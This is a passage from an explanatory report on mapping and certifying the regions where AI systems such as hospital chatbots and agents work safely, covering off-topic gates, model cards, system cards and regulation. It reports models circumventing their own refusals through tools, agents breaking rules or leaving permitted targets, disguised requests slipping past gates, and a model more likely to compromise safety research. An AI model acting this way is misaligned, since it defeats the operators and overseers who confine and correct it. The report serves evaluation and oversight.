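Operators of chatbots often rely on the model itself as the gate. A hospital may instruct a chatbot to help with appointments and refuse everything else. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well such instructions work. They gave 20 open models 21 different jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments or answering staff questions, with written rules for each. The models then received three kinds of request:

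- questions that belonged to the job
- factual exam questions that had nothing to do with it
- the same exam questions after another language model had disguised them as part of the job

Lei and colleagues report that the models failed to refuse 12.24% of the plain off-topic questions and 70.72% of the disguised ones. These figures seem to describe mainly the larger models. The averages for the 12 models in the paper's main English results are about 30% and 74%. The best closed models of 2025 did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to refuse under 1% of both kinds, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 5%. GPT-5 failed to refuse only 2% of the plain questions but 37% of the disguised ones.

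The exam questions were harmless, so a model that answers one may still refuse a dangerous request. The test measures whether an operator can confine a model to a region. This matters because a certificate for appointments covers only appointments.

One mistake can also lead to more. Llama 3.3 70B, in the role of a staff helper, refused 69% of disguised questions, but only 3% after it had answered one in the same conversation. An evaluator who tests each request in a new conversation would miss this.

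A stricter gate can also reject legitimate requests. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each request telling the model to focus on its original instructions. With Llama 3.3 70B, refusals of disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of legitimate questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusals rose from 37% to 94%, but acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 97% to 57%. Evaluators should therefore report how often a system wrongly accepts requests and how often it wrongly refuses them. *AgentBoundary* (2026) does this for agents that use tools, with sets of four similar tasks in which details such as a missing permission determine whether the agent should act.

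More recent work suggests that a model's refusals don't reliably limit its actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a test with 2,304 prompts, models often used a tool to do what they had refused to do in chat. In the worst cases, they did so for 66% of the requests they had refused. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents assigned to probe a computer network stay within the permitted targets. It scores this separately from success, because an agent can go outside those targets and still fail at its task. The researchers call the study a pilot and its results for individual models provisional.

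### Gates written in ordinary code

Operators can often replace the model's judgement about actions with a few lines of code. For example, an airline's software can check that a flight has not yet departed before it lets an agent cancel the ticket. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 126 rules for three kinds of agent: airline customer service, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the rules (74%), and nearly all of those needed only simple checks.

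When the rules appeared only in the agents' instructions, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. With the code in place they broke none, which was guaranteed because the code rejects every call that breaks a rule. The agents also did not complete fewer tasks. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% with the voice assistant and from 68% to 70% with the airline, although the second difference could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message prompts the agent to try a safer way when it would otherwise have finished the task wrongly.

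Code cannot check whether an agent has invented a fact or given medical advice in a neutral tone. Rules about such behavior still need a model as judge, and that model will make mistakes.

### The cost of a leaking gate

Even a small leak can dominate a system's failure rate. Let c be the certified traffic share and p the failure rate in the certified region. Let ℓ be the share of all other requests that the gate wrongly admits, and q the failure rate among those. If the gate admits all certified requests, the failure rate among the requests served is

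(c p + (1 − c) ℓ q) / (c + (1 − c) ℓ).

Suppose that 70% of requests to the hospital's chatbot fall in a region certified at 0.1% failure, and that the gate admits 2% of the rest. Of 100,000 requests, the chatbot serves 70,000 from the certified region and fails on 70. It also serves 600 from outside the region. If it fails on all of those, it has 670 failures in 70,600 requests, or about 0.95%. This is over nine times the certified rate, and about 90% of the failures come from less than 1% of the requests served.

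The gate is still valuable, since without it the chatbot would fail on 30% of all requests. The table gives the results for other leaks, including the two averages that Lei and colleagues reported:

| Other requests wrongly admitted | Failure rate if all of these fail | Failure rate if one in ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.23% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 2% | 0.95% | 0.18% |
| 12.24% | 5.1% | 0.59% |
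| 70.72% | 23% | 2.4% |

To keep the worst-case failure rate at 0.2%, the gate must admit no more than 0.23% of the requests it should refuse. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 1,280 such requests with none admitted. The result would hold for ordinary users, but the gate admits deliberately disguised requests at a different rate, which evaluators have to measure separately.

Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by testing the chatbot and the gate together. If they draw their sample from the requests that the gate admits, the measured failure rate already includes the effect of the gate's mistakes. The confidence thresholds in the section on conformal prediction work this way. However, the certificate then applies only to that gate and that stream of traffic, so the evaluators have to repeat the test if either changes.

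### When the map expires

A map can also become wrong while the system stays exactly the same. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, study obstacles that appear after deployment and stay, such as a new rack of shelves in the warehouse. They start from a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state x and meets three conditions:

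- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B(next state) ≤ λB(x) at every state that is not unsafe, for some fixed λ between 0 and 1.

If B is zero or negative now, the third condition keeps it zero or negative at the next step, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. Adding a rack makes some safe states unsafe. If B is negative in any of those states, the second condition no longer holds and the certificate is void.

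Lv and colleagues repair the certificate only around the new obstacle. They draw a box around it and first look for a new function inside the box without changing the controller. If that fails, they adjust the controller inside the box, and as a last resort they retrain it there. They then check that the system stays safe when it crosses into or out of the box. In tests on four tasks with five new obstacles, the repair always succeeded and took tens of seconds on average, whereas retraining from scratch usually failed. The repaired controllers scored 16.2% lower on their original tasks. The robot also needs a way to notice the rack and somewhere safe to wait during the repair.

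Kresse and colleagues repair a controller by changing its action only in selected cells. A different action in one cell can still take the robot to places it never reached before, so their method repeats the verification from the earliest step that the change could affect.

When a developer releases a new version of a language model, its behaviour may change in any cell, so all the labels go back to "unknown" until someone repeats the tests. FEARL partly avoids this because its certificate covers every list of numbers the foundation model could send. The operator can replace that model and keep the map, as long as the small network stays the same. However, the new model may steer the robot into uncertified places more often, which would lower the certified traffic share.

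Operators can decide what to recheck from the kind of change:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every label, and the gate if it uses the model | All cells, starting with those that have the most traffic or could cause the most harm |
| New instructions, tools or permissions | Labels for the cells they affect | Those cells, and the refusal of requests that involve the new tools |
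| New obstacle, worn brakes or replaced sensor | Proofs that assumed the old conditions | The affected region, the gate's readings and the fallback |
| Different users or topics | The traffic share and any bound based on past traffic | A fresh sample of requests, including refused ones |
| Stricter safety property | Every "safe" label that relied on the old one | All regions certified as safe |

The gate's records can provide an early warning. If the share of refused requests or replaced actions suddenly rises, the traffic or the surroundings have probably changed. Leaks don't appear in those records, because the gate has counted the leaked cases as safe, so operators also need people to check a random sample of the cases the gate admitted.

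Repeating the tests takes less work than making the first map, because the cells and the requests already exist. But the old requests are only useful if the developer has not trained the new version on them. An operator that shares its test requests with the developer, for example to get a failure fixed, will need new ones for the next version.

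## Writing the report and judging it

An operator can repeat the tests on a new version only if someone recorded what the old tests covered. For AI models, that record is usually a model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page card with every trained model.

### How close a model card comes to a region report

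A card has nine sections, and these four describe where the model works:

- **Intended use:** the uses and users that the developers had in mind, and the uses they consider out of scope.
- **Factors:** whatever may change the model's performance, such as groups of people, types of camera or lighting.
- **Metrics:** the measures of error, the decision thresholds and the uncertainty.
- **Quantitative analyses:** the results for each factor and for combinations of factors.

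The report includes combinations of factors because results for single factors can hide the combination with the worst result. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so Black women got neither job.

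One of the paper's sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card gives four error rates for each combination of gender and age group, with 95% confidence intervals. When the program reports that an older man is smiling, it is wrong much more often than for other groups. But the card sets no limit on acceptable errors, so a reader cannot tell whether older men belong in a safe cell or an unsafe one.

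Only some boundaries in a model card are easy to check. Mitchell and colleagues suggest warnings such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", which a program can enforce by counting tokens. The smile detector's card rules out detecting emotions, but no program can enforce that, because the photograph is the same whatever the user wants to learn from it.

A card also has no "unknown" label, although a careful reader can often work out what is unknown. Developers are supposed to list the factors that matter and the ones they tested, and explain any difference. For the smile detector, skin type and lighting matter, but the test photographs had labels only for gender and age. Splitting the four tested groups by the six standard skin types would give 24 cells, and the card has no result for any of them.

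Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card before general-purpose models existed. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the model card has a section for ethical considerations but none dedicated to safety evaluations.

### What published cards contain

Almost every popular model now has a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found one for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) found cards for 993 of 1,000 popular models, but only 231 of the 926 in English had at least 1,000 words. A shorter card is not necessarily worse, since 1,000 words fill roughly two pages.

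The content of model cards is a bigger problem. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, while about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 section names, which makes it hard for a program to find.

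Chae and colleagues report a higher figure for safety, 75%, but they counted cards that contain certain keywords. Many of these cards have only a general disclaimer, such as "may generate harmful content", without the test conditions or the failures testers saw. Such a disclaimer applies equally to every cell, so an operator cannot use it to decide anything.

A model's popularity is a poor guide to the quality of its card. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80% and found that the popular ones had longer cards. But among the top 500, Chae and colleagues found no relationship between downloads and the number of safety keywords. The developer's identity predicted the number of keywords much better.

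*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. Six included some assessment of risks. None explained which factors affect the model's accuracy or stated how long its safety measures would stay in force. A region report needs both, because the factors are the axes of its map and the duration determines when the map expires.

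Readers can rarely check the numbers either. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum answer length, was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

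### A frontier system card and the three labels

Developers of the most advanced models publish much longer system cards. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 with a shared card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The release is therefore a small map, with one region for the public and another for approved users.

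*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card in order. The table compares its main chapters with the labels of a region report.

| Chapter | Subject | Labels that such tests can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | None, but it helps to identify the version |
| 2 | Thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework: biological threats, autonomy, alignment | Unsafe if the model shows the dangerous ability, otherwise usually unknown |
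| 3 | Cyberattacks | The same as for chapter 2 |
| 4 | Safeguards and harmlessness | Safe up to a stated rate, for requests like the ones sampled |
| 5 | Agents, including influence campaigns and instructions hidden in web pages or files | Unsafe for every attack that works, and unknown if a search finds none |

Random sampling can support a verdict of "safe" only for the kind of question in chapter 4. A reader who wants to map where the system is safe also has to separate the results for Mythos from those for Fable. Anthropic itself confused the two in its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two days after publication it corrected several figures that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable".

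System cards also often compare one model with another. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is good evidence of improvement on those tasks. To label a cell, though, evaluators need the rate itself, because half as many flags could mean a rate of 0.01% or 10%, and they should make different decisions in each case.

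### Rules that tie a system to a stated use

In some fields, the law already requires a statement of where a system works. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act obliges suppliers of high-risk systems to provide instructions for use, which must cover:

- the intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect, and known circumstances that could affect them
- foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
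- performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate
- human oversight, expected lifetime and maintenance

These are most of the fields of a region report. The article does not require confidence levels or a list of untested conditions.

Organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions. An organisation that changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

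The listed uses include triage of emergency patients. A hospital chatbot would probably count as high-risk if it decides which patients are emergencies, but probably not if it only moves appointments. Suppliers therefore have a reason to describe a chatbot's purpose narrowly, even if they expect patients to write to it about chest pain.

The US Food and Drug Administration authorises a medical device for a stated use. In 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and only photographs from one model of camera. A clinic can check all these conditions before it uses the program. IDx-DR also has a gate, which withholds a diagnosis if the image quality is too low. In a study of 900 patients, the program was right for about 87% of those with more than mild disease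 and about 90% of the others.

A manufacturer that wants to make a major change to a device's intended use has to return to the FDA. Doctors, however, may generally use an authorised device for other purposes, so the intended use restricts manufacturers more than doctors.

### A one-page region report

The following report is for an invented hospital whose assistant answers patients' messages.

| Field | Entry |
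|---|---|
| Version | Assistant 3.2, with its language model, instructions, linked hospital documents and gate |
| Space | Messages sent through the hospital's website, divided by topic (4), language (2) and patient (adult or child) into 16 cells. A message that mentions a new symptom belongs to "new symptoms", whatever else it asks |
| Outside the space | Other languages and attachments (4% of all messages), and deliberate attempts to mislead the assistant |
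| Safety property | The answer contradicts nothing in the hospital's written guidance, and it sends anyone who reports one of 12 listed warning signs to emergency care. Two nurses judge every answer |
| Test data | 1,000 messages per cell, drawn at random from October 2025 to September 2026 |
| Label rule | Fixed before testing. Safe: 0 to 2 failures. Unsafe: 21 or more. Unknown: 3 to 20, or not tested |
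| Confidence | 95% that no "safe" cell has a failure rate above 1% and no "unsafe" cell has one below 1% |
| Certified volume | 6 of 16 cells (37.5%) |
| Certified traffic share | 67% |
| Certified unsafe | 4 cells, 15% of traffic |
| Unknown | 6 cells, 18% of traffic (15% undecided after testing, 3% not tested) |
| Gate | Admits only messages in safe cells. In tests, it wrongly admitted 6 of 3,000 messages (at most 0.4%, with 95% confidence) and wrongly refused 3% |
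| Fallback | A nurse answers within four hours. Messages with a listed warning sign get the emergency number at once |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or any change to the model, instructions, documents or gate |

This table shows the number of failures in each cell, its label and its share of traffic:

| Topic | Adults, English | Adults, Spanish | Children, English | Children, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
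| Appointments | 0, safe (36%) | 1, safe (8%) | 0, safe (6%) | 2, safe (2%) |
| Preparing for a procedure | 1, safe (12%) | 2, safe (3%) | 9, unknown (2%) | Not tested (1%) |
| Medicines | 6, unknown (10%) | 14, unknown (3%) | 38, unsafe (2%) | Not tested (1%) |
| New symptoms | 27, unsafe (9%) | 41, unsafe (2%) | 63, unsafe (2%) | Not tested (1%) |

The label rule follows from the confidence level. Dividing a 5% risk of error equally among 16 cells allows 0.31% for each. If a cell's true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of two or fewer failures in 1,000 messages would be 0.27%, and the chance of 21 or more would be 0.15%. The chance of three or fewer would be 1.0%, which exceeds the 0.31% limit.

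The hospital receives about 55,000 messages a year within this space, so each untested cell received only about 550 of them. Even if the assistant had passed on all 550, the cell would have stayed unknown, because this confidence level requires at least 574 passes in a row.

The assistant's average failure rate on the tested messages, weighted by traffic, was 0.7%. The assistant would have passed a 1% limit on that average, even though it fails on 2.7% to 6.3% of messages about new symptoms.

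Failures also occur in the "safe" cells, which receive about 37,000 messages a year. The observed rates suggest about 17 failures a year, but the certificate allows for up to 370. Messages that the gate wrongly lets through could add about 70 more. The hospital could reasonably demand a stricter limit for procedures, because a wrong answer about fasting may cause a complication during surgery, while one about an appointment may waste a morning.

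Making the map took a lot of nurses' time. They judged 13,000 answers, about 870 hours of work at two minutes per answer. The fallback also needs nurses, because more than 50 messages a day still go to them.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a region report can start with these questions:

| Question | A bad answer |
|---|---|
| What exactly counts as a failure? | "Unsafe or inappropriate content" |
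| Who judged the answers, and how often are they wrong? | "An AI judge scored every response" |
| Who chose the space, and what lies outside it? | "99% of the space is safe", in a space padded with harmless cases |
| Which users are missing? | "We tested with typical users" |
| Can the operator tell which cell a case belongs to? | "Not for use by vulnerable people" |
| How many independent cases did each cell get? | "We ran 10,000 prompts in total" |
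| Did the evaluators fix the cells before they saw the results? | "Testing showed that the model is reliable on these topics" |
| How much is unknown, and why? | "No problems found" for cells that nobody tested |
| How often does the gate admit the wrong cases? | "The model refuses out-of-scope requests" |
| What happens to the cases it refuses? | "Users should exercise caution" |
| Which cells have become worse since the last version? | "Overall safety has improved" |
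| When does the certificate end? | "We update our models continuously" |
| Can anyone else repeat the test? | "The test set is confidential" |

Even published research often doesn't define the property it studies. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 82% gave no working definition of "bias". About 80% examined gender, but only 21% examined age.

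Age also matters for the question about missing users. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers evaluate AI against an implicit model of a cognitively typical adult, although people are most vulnerable at the beginning and end of life. The invented hospital example has separate cells for children but none for patients with dementia, who may leave out details the assistant needs.

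A precise percentage can be impossible to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example claim that a training method leads to "refusal on 99% of jailbreak variants". To assess it, a reviewer needs the jailbreaks, the principles used in training, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. Developers typically withhold the jailbreaks and do not publish the scoring rules.

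Developers have little reason to emphasise cells that have become worse, so reviewers should look for them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, discusses a finding in the card by the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. The researchers judged that Anthropic had placed this and other setbacks quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some other respects.

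The same review describes a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. Hidden changes like this make a map less reliable, because an operator who tests a cell while such a safeguard is active may get a different result later, even though the version number is the same.

The hospital's report has gaps too. It states how many messages the evaluators tested but not how many patients wrote them. If the same few families sent most of the messages about children, the evidence for those cells is weaker than it looks. The certified traffic share of 67% also leaves out the 4% of messages outside the space. Including them lowers the share to about 64%.

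### Objections to publishing maps

Decision-makers may not have time to read a map. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, has 319 pages. The policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions, so the researchers display the same records in two ways. The default view is a short summary of what a test measures, its main weakness and its intended use. Technical readers can switch to a view that shows settings and missing fields.

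A region report can work in the same way, with a one-page summary for the hospital's director and the individual results behind it. The summary has to show the unsafe and unknown shares as prominently as the safe share, or it will give false reassurance.

AI can do some of the writing. Toma and colleagues used language models to draft cards from developers' files and papers. Of 48 cards, 54% were entirely correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate section. The drafts matched the human versions least well in sections that require judgement, such as the caveats. When the researchers used a model to reorganise existing cards, they told it to write "Not available" wherever information was missing. This is close to an "unknown" label, but someone still has to run a test to fill the gap.

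The objection that maps help attackers is harder to answer. In the earlier example of a model with 1,000 cells, one cell gave dangerous help in half of all attempts. An attacker who picked cells at random would need 2,000 attempts on average to get that help, but only two with a map that names the cell. Developers should repair or block such a cell before describing it publicly.

The hospital's map doesn't carry this risk, because patients want correct answers and gain nothing from finding the cells where the assistant fails. An evaluator can therefore decide cell by cell what to publish. For dangerous capabilities, a public report could give the number of unsafe cells and the strength of the evidence, and a regulator could receive descriptions of those cells. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes similar compromises, such as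 redacting sensitive details that are not essential to the results and restricting who can read high-risk reports. The public then has to trust the regulator's judgment of the descriptions, so this arrangement works only if the regulator is independent of the developer.

Maps can also shift responsibility to the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. This is fair if the hospital could have recognised that a message was outside the safe cells and had a working way to block it. It is unfair if the boundary depends on something only the maker knows, or if the maker's gate let the message through.

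The parties can settle much of this in advance by naming who is responsible for each field. The maker could answer for the labels and the gate, and the hospital for the traffic share, the fallback and the decision to go live. Chae and colleagues point out that a model card can't enforce this division because it only provides information. Binding duties have to come from a contract, a licence or the law.

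This protection is weak for models that anyone can download. Only 21% of the 500 models in their study came with an acceptable-use policy, and 61% had permissive open-source licences, which leave little legal room for such restrictions. A hospital that downloads one has to test its own cells and build its own gate, or buy the testing and the gate from someone who will accept liability.
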